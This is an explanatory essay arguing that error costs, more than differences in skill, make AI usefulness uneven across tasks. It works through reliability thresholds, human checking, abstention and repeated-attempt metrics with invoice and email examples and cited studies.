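# Reliability thresholds, error costs and how capable AI appears

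## The claim that error costs make AI look uneven

People in many lines of work use artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to draft text, write code and suggest ideas. Companies and individuals have been slower to let AI drive a car or move money unsupervised. The usual explanation is that AI is better at some tasks than at others. Another is that AI may succeed about equally often at two tasks but be worth using for only one, because mistakes in the other do too much harm.

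Suppose a model gets 97% of its work right at both drafting emails and paying invoices, and each correct output saves $5 of somebody's time. Suppose also that a bad draft costs the user $1 of time to read and discard, while a bad payment (wrong account, wrong amount, paid twice) costs $500 to fix. Over 1,000 emails, the 970 good drafts are worth $4,850 and the 30 bad ones cost $30, so the user comes out $4,820 ahead and calls the model good at email. Over 1,000 invoices, the 970 correct payments are also worth $4,850, but the 30 bad ones cost $15,000. The company loses $10,150, and its finance manager concludes that AI can't do accounts payable, even though the model was as accurate with invoices as with emails.

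### Terms

When the user and the finance manager talk about whether the model is "good", they mean its usefulness rather than its skill. *Skill* here is how often a system gets a kind of task right, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. *Usefulness* is whether relying on the system for a task beats the alternative, taking errors and checking into account. The model in the example is equally skilled at both jobs but useful at only one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar distinction in August 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They wrote that a system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but cannot do it reliably. Their example was an AI travel agent that nobody would keep using because it books the wrong destination one time in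 ten.

*Error cost* is the loss that a wrong output causes when someone acts on it, beyond the lost value of a right one. In the example, it is $1 for an email and $500 for an invoice. The *reliability threshold* of a task is the success rate above which using the system is worthwhile, and it rises as the error cost grows relative to the value of a success. A task with a low threshold has high *error tolerance*. Error tolerance depends on the task and its setting, so people can change it without changing the AI. For example, a company can make paying invoices more tolerant of errors by holding every payment for a day and letting a clerk cancel the bad ones.

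*Jaggedness* is unevenness across tasks that people would expect to be similarly hard. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner illustrates it with tasks that seem about equally difficult to us, some of which are easy for AI while others are beyond it. The phrase "jagged frontier" goes back to a 2023 experiment with consultants. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) add that the comparison is always with people, so a model whose strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern would count as smooth, even if it were worse than people at everything. They propose measuring jaggedness by the spread of a model's scores in human standard deviations. For instance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the expert average on a mathematics contest and one below the human average on a set of visual puzzles.

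That calculation leaves out the consequences of mistakes, so it measures jaggedness in skill, whereas the finance manager's complaint is about jaggedness in usefulness. Morris and colleagues allow for this difference. They treat the tasks people actually use a model for as something to profile separately, and they expect the jaggedness users perceive to differ from what benchmarks (standard tests of AI) show. The error-cost explanation holds that usefulness can be very jagged even where skill is nearly smooth.

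Percentages show this poorly because the differences that matter all fall just below 100%. Engineers therefore count reliability in *nines*, where each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate.

| Success rate | Nines | Errors per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |

The model in the example makes 300 errors per 10,000 tasks, or about one and a half nines of reliability. Moving from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it removes nine in every ten errors. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before.

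### The argument

Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. AI succeeds at similar rates on two kinds of task.
2. One kind tolerates errors and the other does not.
3. People judge how capable AI is by whether they can use its output.

So AI appears more capable at the first kind.

The conclusion also requires the shared success rate to fall between the two reliability thresholds. A model that was right 10% of the time would not be worth using for either job in the example, while one that was right 99.99% of the time would be worth using for both. If error costs were the only cause of the gap between email and invoices, the gap would therefore be temporary. It would appear when AI passed the lower threshold and disappear when it passed the higher one.

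Premise 2 is the least controversial. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a harmless formatting error and a deleted file lower an average success rate equally. In *New Paper*, a post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that AI working on its own in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines, or between one error per 1,000 tasks and one per 100,000, before reliability stops being an issue. Tools whose output a person reviews get a "discount", meaning they can be less reliable.

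The argument depends more on premise 1, which has less evidence behind it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra about how quickly AI can spread through the economy, Narayanan argued that low versus high error cost "explains a lot of the gaps" between where AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves) work well and where they don't. He found "deep research" tools, which search the web and write a report, more useful than an agent that shops online. A mistake is more costly when an agent is spending money than when it is only producing text. This is probably the most direct statement of the claim by a prominent researcher, but Narayanan was speaking from experience and gave no success rates for either tool. The shopping agent may simply fail more often, since it also has to work its way through web pages built for people. The examples fit the error-cost explanation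 but don't establish that the two tools are equally skilled.

Premise 3 is about psychology, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. More errors therefore lowered bids, but only mildly, given that someone who expected the observed success rate to continue could have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. (Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and may have doubted their ability to do so well.) Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly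 more than errors on hard ones. This fits premise 3, since it suggests that people cared more about getting a usable diagram than about whether the pattern of failures was strange. The experiment did not test the effect of error costs, because the reward was the same for every diagram and a failure never cost more than the price of the attempt.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) varied the stakes and found no support for the idea that people automatically think less of AI when its mistakes cost them more. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented disease in computer-drawn creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and stood to lose a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose £4.50. Both groups reported the same median trust, and the high-stakes group followed wrong advice more often. The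 study was small, and both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt different to them.

Outside the laboratory, the pattern looks closer to what premise 3 requires. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews with users of its Claude models, unreliability was the most common worry, at 27%. Many users had both relied on AI for decisions and been harmed by its mistakes, and people in law, finance, government and healthcare brought this up at nearly twice the average rate. Errors have serious consequences in those fields, but AI may also make more errors there, and interviews cannot show whether it does. Nearly half of lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions. The same person can find AI both unreliable and useful, presumably because errors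 matter more in some legal tasks than in others.

Premise 3 may hold up better if it is broadened to cover which performances people look at when they judge AI in general. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best work and others by its worst, and that they form different views of how capable it is and how fast it is improving. Judging by the best attempt is reasonable when one success is enough, as with a proof that a computer can check, and judging by the worst is reasonable when one failure can do irreversible harm. People who work mostly on the second kind of problem will tend to describe AI as less capable than people who work mostly on the first, even when both use the same model.

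### Rival explanations and three readings

The main rival explanation is that AI's skill is uneven. AI may get payments wrong more often than emails, in which case the finance manager is right. The other explanation is that people may favour AI wherever they can quickly tell a good output from a bad one, however much harm a bad one would do.

The email example, like many real ones, does not separate error cost from ease of checking, since mistakes in a draft do little harm and the draft is quick to read over. In *Are better models better?*, Evans noted in January 2025 that mistakes in a draft email are easy to see and fix. He contrasted this with his attempts to get ChatGPT to find how many elevator operators the 1980 US census had counted. It kept returning wrong numbers. He objected less to the errors than to having no way to spot them without doing the whole search himself, which would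 be a problem even if the number mattered little. Narayanan separates the two factors in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. He says AI can be worth using because verifying the output is faster than doing the work, as when someone searches for a product that meets a specification, and that there are also uses where errors do not matter, such as suggesting ideas.

People who attribute AI's unevenness to error costs differ in how much they think those costs explain. The *strong reading* is that error costs account for nearly all of the unevenness. It predicts that success rates on tasks people find similarly hard will be close together whether mistakes do little harm or a lot. It also predicts that making errors much less harmful, for instance by making payments reversible, will make the same model useful at once with no gain in skill. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*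 (2026) comes near this position. The paper estimates how far AI can replace human work by taking what AI can technically do and applying a heavy penalty for commercial and physical risk, on the grounds that managers resist handing high-stakes decisions to systems that fail unpredictably. But it also gives lack of skill a role, attributing the resilience of manual work to how hard movement and sensing are for machines.

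On the *middle reading*, skill does differ between tasks, and error costs magnify the difference. Suppose the model gets 99.5% of one company's invoices right but only 97% of another's, because the second company's suppliers send crumpled scans. At the prices used above, the first company gains $2,475 per 1,000 invoices and the second loses $10,150. In email, the same gap in skill would only reduce the gain from $4,970 to $4,820. This reading predicts that differences in skill are measurable but much smaller than differences in usefulness, and that the gap in usefulness narrows but does not close when errors become cheap. *The Shape of AI*, an essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, describes a case that fits this reading well. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence, in two days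 instead of roughly twelve work-years. The AI could not open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. These failings made up less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick argues that they were enough to rule out full automation.

On the *weak reading*, error cost is one of several factors. Toner lists other sources of jaggedness, including whether a task offers a clear signal of success to train on, whether its context can be put into text for the model, whether someone is trying to trick the system, and whether the work is physical. Rabanser and colleagues call the gap between capability and reliability one possible reason among others why AI has not yet upended the labour market. If they are right, much of the unevenness should remain after accounting for error cost. AI should be of little use for some tasks where mistakes do little harm, and people should still rely on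 it for some where the harm is serious.

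## How the cost of an error sets the reliability a task requires

Whichever of these readings is right, the argument depends on working out the success rate a task requires from the cost of an error. A short calculation does this by weighing what a system earns when it is right against what it loses when it is wrong. The calculation extends easily to cover human labour and checking.

### The threshold for unchecked use

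Let p be the system's success rate, V the value of a right output and L the error cost. If nobody checks the output, each task brings in V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average it earns

pV − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L / (V + L).

Equivalently, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), must exceed L/V. If the loss from an error is four times the value of a success, the system must succeed more than four times for every failure, a success rate above 80%.

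This version of the email and invoice example has higher error costs than before (all prices are invented for illustration). The model still gets 97% of both jobs right, and a right output is still worth $5, but a bad email now costs $2 and a bad payment $2,000, perhaps because the money has gone abroad. Email needs a success rate of 2/7, or 29%, to break even, so the model is far above the threshold and earns about $4.79 per email. Invoices need 2,000/2,005, or 99.75%, so the model loses about $55 on each one. In odds, the model succeeds about 32 times for every failure, while email requires 0.4 successes per failure and invoices require 400.

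When L is much larger than V, the tolerable error rate is roughly V/L, so every tenfold rise in the error cost adds about one nine to the requirement. At $2,000 per bad payment, the company can tolerate one error in about 400 invoices, and at $20,000, one in about 4,000. Two office tasks that feel similar to the person doing them can easily differ a thousandfold in error cost, so their thresholds can be three nines apart.

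Machine-learning researchers have long used this kind of rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies it to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. A classifier should pick the category with the lowest expected cost, even if another category is more probable, so a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 in customer annoyance if it was not. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, but a $10,000 payment only if it is about 98% likely. The threshold can therefore vary from case to case within a single task.

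People's stated standards differ in the direction the rule predicts. In a September 2024 survey reported in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), 170 people rated how important accuracy was in the AI tools they used. At work, 24.1% called it extremely important, compared with 8.8% in personal life. The survey had no questions about how many errors people would accept or what an error would cost them, so its results don't show whether their standards rise as steeply as L/V.

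### Comparing AI with a person

The rule so far compares using AI with leaving the task undone. But somebody has to pay the invoices, so the company is really choosing between the AI and a clerk, who also makes mistakes. Suppose the clerk succeeds at rate h and costs w per task, while the AI costs a. The clerk is worth hV − (1 − h)L − w, and the AI is worth pV − (1 − p)L − a. The AI comes out ahead when

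p > h − (w − a) / (V + L).

V must be the value of a correctly paid invoice alone, because w already counts the clerk's time. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake, measuring some costs from one starting point and some from another, and finds it in a well-known set of German credit data. The costs supplied with the data are 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although refusing either leaves the bank with the same cash.

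The first rule is a special case of the second. If the clerk never makes a mistake and costs exactly V more than the AI, the threshold is again L/(V + L). Real clerks do make mistakes, and this matters more as the stakes rise. The table keeps V at $5 and assumes a clerk who is right 99.5% of the time and costs $4 more per task than the AI.

| Error cost | Success rate needed to beat leaving the task undone | Success rate needed to beat the clerk |
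|---|---|---|
| $2 | 28.6% | 42.4% |
| $200 | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| $2,000 | 99.75% | 99.30% |
| $20,000 | 99.975% | 99.48% |

When errors are cheap, the saving in wages makes up for many mistakes, and the AI can get more than half of the emails wrong and still be a better deal than the clerk. When errors are expensive, the $4 saved in wages allows almost no extra errors, so the threshold in the right-hand column approaches 99.5% but never exceeds it. High-stakes tasks therefore require an AI about as reliable as the person it replaces, which may be well short of perfect. An AI that is more accurate than the clerk and no more expensive is the better choice at any error cost. Proposals to judge self-driving cars against human drivers rely on the same reasoning.

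(For an optional task, the AI has to clear both columns. If even the clerk loses money on a job that nobody needs done, beating the clerk is no reason to do it.)

### Why people may ask more of machines

In practice, people often require AI to be more reliable than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that began using an AI system to sort knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. The system misclassified the first patient, and the team became sceptical. They then polled their radiology department on how many mistakes would be acceptable. The 44 staff whose answers they counted would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. In an earlier validation, the system had erred in 13% of cases and people in 10–14%. By the formula, a cheaper system should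 get slightly more leeway than a person, but the staff gave it much less. It was an informal phone poll at a morning meeting, with secretaries voting alongside radiologists, so the exact figures don't mean much.

Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, after the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to stake a bonus on a person's forecasts (usually their own) or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in all five studies, and people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airlines. The 741 participants who watched both perform before choosing were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.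 Seeing the model make mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it in every study that tested this, but seeing a person make larger mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in the person. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

The studies used simple statistical models, and participants could win at most about $10, so the results may not carry over to a company choosing software. The aversion also seems to depend on how much control people have. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

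Other evidence is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how US military cadets and members of the public used AI advice when identifying aircraft. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and did so more often than they accepted wrong advice. That looks like aversion, although people might also discount correct advice from a human stranger. But Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) found almost no sign of aversion in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, a study of decisions made by AI. They asked 181 people, most of them with the eye disease, to rank 13 ways of having their scans read. The error rate and the presence of a second reader each accounted for about a third of people's preferences. Whether the first reader was a human or an AI accounted for 11%, the least of the four factors. Respondents were volunteers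 from a charity's mailing list, and half of those who started the survey didn't finish it. Still, most of them were judging something that affected their own sight, and their preferences depended mostly on the factors that should matter under the formula.

A higher bar for machines can also be reasonable, and one reason is liability. If a court or a customer punishes a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's, L is larger for the machine. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts legal liability, regulatory penalties and lost reputation as part of the cost of an automated error. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a German ruling that held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users knew not to trust AI output blindly.

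Another reason is that copies of one system can all fail in the same way. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports interviews in Sweden in which participants forgave radiologists' mistakes far more readily than a machine's, mostly because they saw mistakes as human. Two participants made the better argument that a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, whereas a systematic fault in an AI could be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 clerks each handle one invoice a day and each gets one in 200 wrong. The company will see about five errors a day and hardly ever more than a dozen. Now suppose one model handles all 1,000 invoices and has a fault that makes it get every invoice wrong on one day in 200. Its average error rate is the same, but its errors come 1,000 at a time. If the company can absorb a dozen bad payments but not 1,000, it should prefer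 the clerks.

### What checking adds

Most companies would not let the model pay invoices unwatched. Suppose a clerk looks over every output first, at a cost of c per task. The clerk finds a share d of the errors, which is the catch rate, and repairs each one for r. Measured against a right output that needed no checking, the expected loss per task is

c + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)(V + L)].

The company pays for the check every time. If the clerk catches an error, the company also pays for a repair. If the clerk misses an error, the company loses L and forgoes V.

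With c = $1, d = 0.95 and r = $3, the expected loss on an invoice is about $4.09. A correct output is worth $5, so the company now earns about $0.91 per invoice instead of losing $55. The model's skill hasn't changed, but checking has lowered the reliability threshold from 99.75% to about 96.1%, just below the model's 97%. Catching 95% of errors cuts the number that get through by a factor of 20, which is equivalent to adding about 1.3 nines of reliability. This is the arithmetic behind the "discount" that Rabanser and colleagues give to tools whose output a person reviews.

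The same check would waste money on emails, because unchecked errors cost only $0.21 per email on average and the check alone costs $1.

However, a small drop in the catch rate can turn the profit on invoices into a loss. At a catch rate of 94% the company earns $0.31 per invoice, and at 93% it loses $0.29. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a very similar model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* and find that such sharp switches are a general feature of it. If delegating one task to the AI is worthwhile on average, so is delegating all the similar ones, so a worker's best choice is usually to delegate all of them or none. A small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can move them from doing the work by hand to delegating all of it. This may explain part of the jaggedness in AI's usefulness, since two teams using the same AI for the same job can reach opposite verdicts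 because one is slightly better at checking.

Huang and colleagues also model repairs more realistically. They assume that a person redoing a failed task succeeds only as often as that person usually does, whereas the invoice calculation assumes that the clerk's repairs always work. If repairs succeed 99.5% of the time, the profit per invoice falls from $0.91 to about $0.62. If the clerk also needlessly sends back one good invoice in 20, at $3 each, these false alarms reduce the profit by another $0.15.

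The bigger doubt is whether people catch close to 95% of errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a pilot study of 2,760 mammogram decisions. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, 28% when it was wrong, and 61% when they didn't consult the AI. Some of the fall to 28% may be because the AI made mistakes on images that are hard for everyone. But if a clerk caught only 28% of bad payments, the company would lose about $39 per invoice even with the check. Reading mammograms is very different from checking an account number, so the example mainly shows that a company should measure its catch rate before relying on it.

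*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests that an organisation measure how well its staff catch errors by giving them a mixture of faulty and sound cases, and testing the same people with and without their automated checking tools. Including sound cases matters because someone who rejects every case catches every faulty one. Comparing the results with and without the tools shows how much catching errors depends on the software, which the organisation would want to know before the software fails.

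Several checks in a row can do better than one. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how reliability rises when passing each check multiplies the odds that an output is right. If a system succeeds 55% of the time and each check multiplies the odds by four, one check raises reliability to 83%, two to 95% and three to almost 99%. This works only if each check finds errors that the previous ones missed, so three reviewers who all skip the account number are hardly better than one.

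At a 95% catch rate, the invoice check is worth running only if it costs no more than $1.91. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes such limits in terms of a verification budget. If checking a task costs more than anyone would pay for the assurance, the task is economically unverifiable, however good the AI is at it.

### Cheap errors and easily caught errors

The formula separates the cost of an error (L) from the ease of checking (reflected in c and d), which the email example treated together. In several common uses of AI, one of these factors raises the required reliability while the other lowers it.

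Brainstorming is hard to check because nobody can be certain whether an idea for a shop name or an experiment is good until someone tries it, and people will disagree about which ideas are good. But a bad suggestion takes only a few seconds to read. If a useful idea saves ten minutes of thought and a useless one wastes five seconds, the reliability threshold is below 1%. AI can therefore be useful for brainstorming even when nobody can grade its ideas. The ease-of-checking explanation does not easily account for this.

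Production code, the software that customers use, is partly checkable. Automated tests run in minutes and catch many mistakes, but some get through, and those can be expensive. Using AI is often still worthwhile because the decision depends on L relative to V, and V is large too, since skilled labour is expensive. Suppose using a model to write a change to a program saves $200 of a programmer's time, the model gets 97% of changes right, and tests catch 80% of the bad ones. If a missed fault costs $5,000, missed faults reduce the expected saving by about $31 per change, leaving aside the cost of tests and repairs.

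When a self-driving car drifts out of its lane, a person may have only a second or two to react. Anyone in the car can see the drift, but the catch rate counts only errors found before they do harm, and seeing an error helps little if it can't be reversed. Checking also takes the driver's full attention for the whole journey, so c is nearly as large as w and little labour is saved.

Searching for a mathematical proof, by contrast, requires only one success in many attempts. A wrong proof could do real damage if people believed it, but a computer can check a fully formal proof with near certainty. A model that finds a proof on 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts. If each attempt costs $5 including the check, and the proof is worth $10,000, the search pays at any success rate above 0.05%.

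Retrying is much less effective with an imperfect checker. If the same 1% model is used with a checker that passes every right answer and catches 99% of wrong ones, 10,000 attempts produce 100 right answers, all of which pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. An accepted answer is then about as likely to be wrong as right. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves a related result for systems that try a task repeatedly and send it to a human expert if no attempt passes an automatic check. Allowing more attempts or a looser check can increase the share of tasks the system completes by itself, but neither guarantees better output.

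How much an error matters also depends on the setting, even within what people would call a single task. A fabricated reference does little harm in notes for a colleague but a lot in a court filing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a case in which lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting AI-written legal research that cited invented cases, although drafting text is the standard example of a use where mistakes matter little. Any comparison of AI's skill across tasks therefore has to specify the setting as well as the activity, because saying that "writing" tolerates errors and "finance" doesn't is too coarse.

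### Declining to answer

A model that is right 97% of the time on average is usually more accurate on some items than on others. Suppose that 90% of the invoices are clean and the model gets 99.9% of those right, while the other 10% are smudged scans and it gets only 70.9% of them right, which still averages 97%. If the model pays the clean invoices unchecked and passes the smudged ones to a clerk, the gain is about $3 per invoice it pays. Over 1,000 invoices, that comes to roughly $2,700, whereas having the model pay all of them would lose about $55,000.

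Knowing when to hand over a task is therefore worth as much as a large gain in skill. The same rule as before applies to each item. Let q be the chance that the system's answer to an item is right. If declining causes no loss, the system should answer when q exceeds L/(V + L). If declined items go to a clerk, it should answer when q exceeds the clerk's reliability minus a small allowance for wages.

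Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should reject an item and leave it for someone else. The machine should reject the item whenever its best guess is not probable enough, and the cut-off depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error. A stricter cut-off reduces errors but increases rejections.

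*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models guess when unsure partly because most benchmarks reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers either right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake and a guess can only help. In the terms used here, those benchmarks set L to zero, treating every task as if it were as forgiving as brainstorming.

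Kalai and colleagues would instead put a *confidence target*, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The best strategy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t. A mistake loses one point at a target of 50%, three at 75% (the paper misprints this as two) and nine at 90%. The penalty equals L/V, so it would be 0.4 points for the emails and 400 for the invoices.

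Training a model to follow such instructions has proved difficult. In an earlier attempt, researchers rewarded a model according to the formula with many different targets, but it kept answering about equally often whatever the target was. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a step in the training method. The method has the model answer each question several times, compares the rewards for those answers, and divides the differences by the spread of the rewards. When a group of answers contains only two different rewards, as many do, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a mistake counts the same at a target of 10% as at 90%. He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down rewards at high targets as training went on, because the penalty grows without limit as the target nears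 100% and was making training unstable.

Their model learned to answer more cautiously when given a higher target. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the target. The model was small, with four billion parameters, and a larger one may come closer. For the invoices, though, a model would have to hit a target of 99.75%, where even a slight overestimate of its own reliability would eliminate the profit.

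That sensitivity is a general weakness of abstention. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities fed into it are wrong. *Operating Imperfect AI* adds that the probabilities can become wrong over time. If suppliers start using a new invoice format, a model that reports 99.9% confidence may be right only 99% of the time, and its output would not show the change.

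### When the error cost is hard to pin down

The threshold can be no more accurate than the estimate of L, and often no estimate exists. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a medical paper, states that in most applications the profit from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown and impossible to measure. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty in a test would ideally reflect the real harm a mistake does, but because that harm depends on the problem, the application and the user, they settle for targets that may be somewhat arbitrary.

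Doctors have found a partial way around this, which is to infer how a patient weighs the possible errors from the level of risk at which they would act. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers can then plot how useful a test is across the range of thresholds that patients might reasonably hold, without settling on one.

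The same method works for the invoices. The 97% model breaks even when an error costs about $162 if its output goes unchecked, or about $2,600 if the clerk checks it. A finance manager who doesn't know whether a bad payment costs $500 or $1,500 on average can still conclude that the model is worth using only with the check. The exact value of L matters only when its plausible range includes a break-even point.

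In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computing occupations. The models scored each task from 0 to 5 for the time or money that AI would save an expert, and again for the harm it might add. Average benefits ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations, and average risks from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had nearly the same benefit (3.71 and 3.74) but different risks (3.58 and 2.69). This fits the idea that error costs vary more between tasks than the gains from AI do. However, the ratings are the opinions of AI models, which human experts checked on a subset of tasks, and the scale is too short to show whether one error is ten times or a thousand times as harmful as another. The risk score also combines the chance of harm with its size, so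 it does not measure L directly.

Rare disasters cause more trouble than ordinary uncertainty because they can make experience a poor guide to L. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 bad payments cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $1.9 million. The average is still about $2,000, so the formula gives the same answer as before. But a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month makes about 30 errors, and in a typical month each costs $100. The company gains $4,850 from the correct payments, loses $3,000 on the bad ones and concludes that the model is profitable. The chance of going a full year without a $1.9 million error is about 70%, so a company with a good track record may not have had its disaster yet.

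Even a company that knew the true average could go wrong by relying on it. Expected value assumes that gains and losses even out over many tasks, which they can't do for a company that a single $1.9 million loss would bankrupt. Such a company should weigh that loss at more than its dollar value. It would do better to limit what any one error can cost, for instance by capping the size of payments the model can make, than to try to add another nine to the model's success rate. The success rate p is also less informative for this company, because its survival depends on how often the worst errors happen, and two systems with the same p may differ greatly in that.

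Attackers make the problem worse. Chawla and colleagues argue that many valuable tasks are held back by a model's worst-case behavior when someone is trying to manipulate it, rather than by its average quality. If a fraudster finds one style of invoice that fools the model, the next thousand invoices may all use it. The 97% measured on ordinary invoices is then of little use to the company, which has no reliable p for the threshold calculation.

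Whoever decides to use the AI may not be the one who pays for its mistakes. Suppose the company bears only $100 of the $2,000 cost of a bad payment, and its suppliers and customers bear the rest. The company's own threshold is then about 95%, so the 97% model earns it an average of $1.85 per invoice while costing the suppliers and customers $57. The model is useful to the company but does far more harm than good overall. Heavy use of AI in a field is therefore weak evidence that errors there cost little, since they may cost little only for the user. Fines and liability rulings move some of the cost back to the people who chose to rely on the AI.

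The same split can occur inside an organisation. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check its work. The worker bears the full effort of checking but may lose less than the employer does when a task fails. Delegating with little checking can therefore be best for the worker but bad for the employer, even when nobody is lazy or misjudges the AI. A more accurate AI can also leave the employer worse off, because some workers respond by delegating tasks they would have done better themselves.

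## What average accuracy leaves out

Most of the calculations so far describe an AI by its average success rate, which can hide large differences. Suppose two agents each complete 75% of a company's tasks on average. The *steady* agent always completes the same three quarters and always fails at the rest. The *erratic* agent has a 75% chance of completing any task each time it tries. A test that runs every task once will give both about the same score.

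### Repeated attempts

Researchers tell such agents apart by running every task several times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to 2021 work on code generation, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. With eight attempts per task, the two agents look like this:

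| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Erratic | 75% | 99.998% | 10% |

The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%. Its pass@8 is nearly 100%, because the chance of eight failures in a row is tiny.

At the earlier prices, where a right payment is worth $5 and a bad one costs $2,000, either agent would lose the company about $496 per invoice if it paid every invoice unchecked, because the expected-value formula depends only on average accuracy. But the company can still use the steady agent. If the same kinds of invoice keep coming in, the company can use trial runs to find out which ones the agent handles correctly, and send the rest to a clerk. It then earns $5 on three quarters of its invoices. The company can't trust the erratic agent with any invoice, because every one carries the same one-in-four risk of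 error.

When a right answer is easy to recognise, the erratic agent is better. It would prove nearly all the theorems if it had eight tries at each and a computer to check the proofs, while the steady agent would still prove only three quarters. Even without a checker, taking the majority answer from nine attempts would make the erratic agent right at least 95% of the time on questions with a single answer. Both methods require attempts that do no harm, so they are little help in a self-driving car.

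Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled human would take. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Always" is imprecise because METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that completes a task 90% of the time would still succeed in all six runs more often than not.

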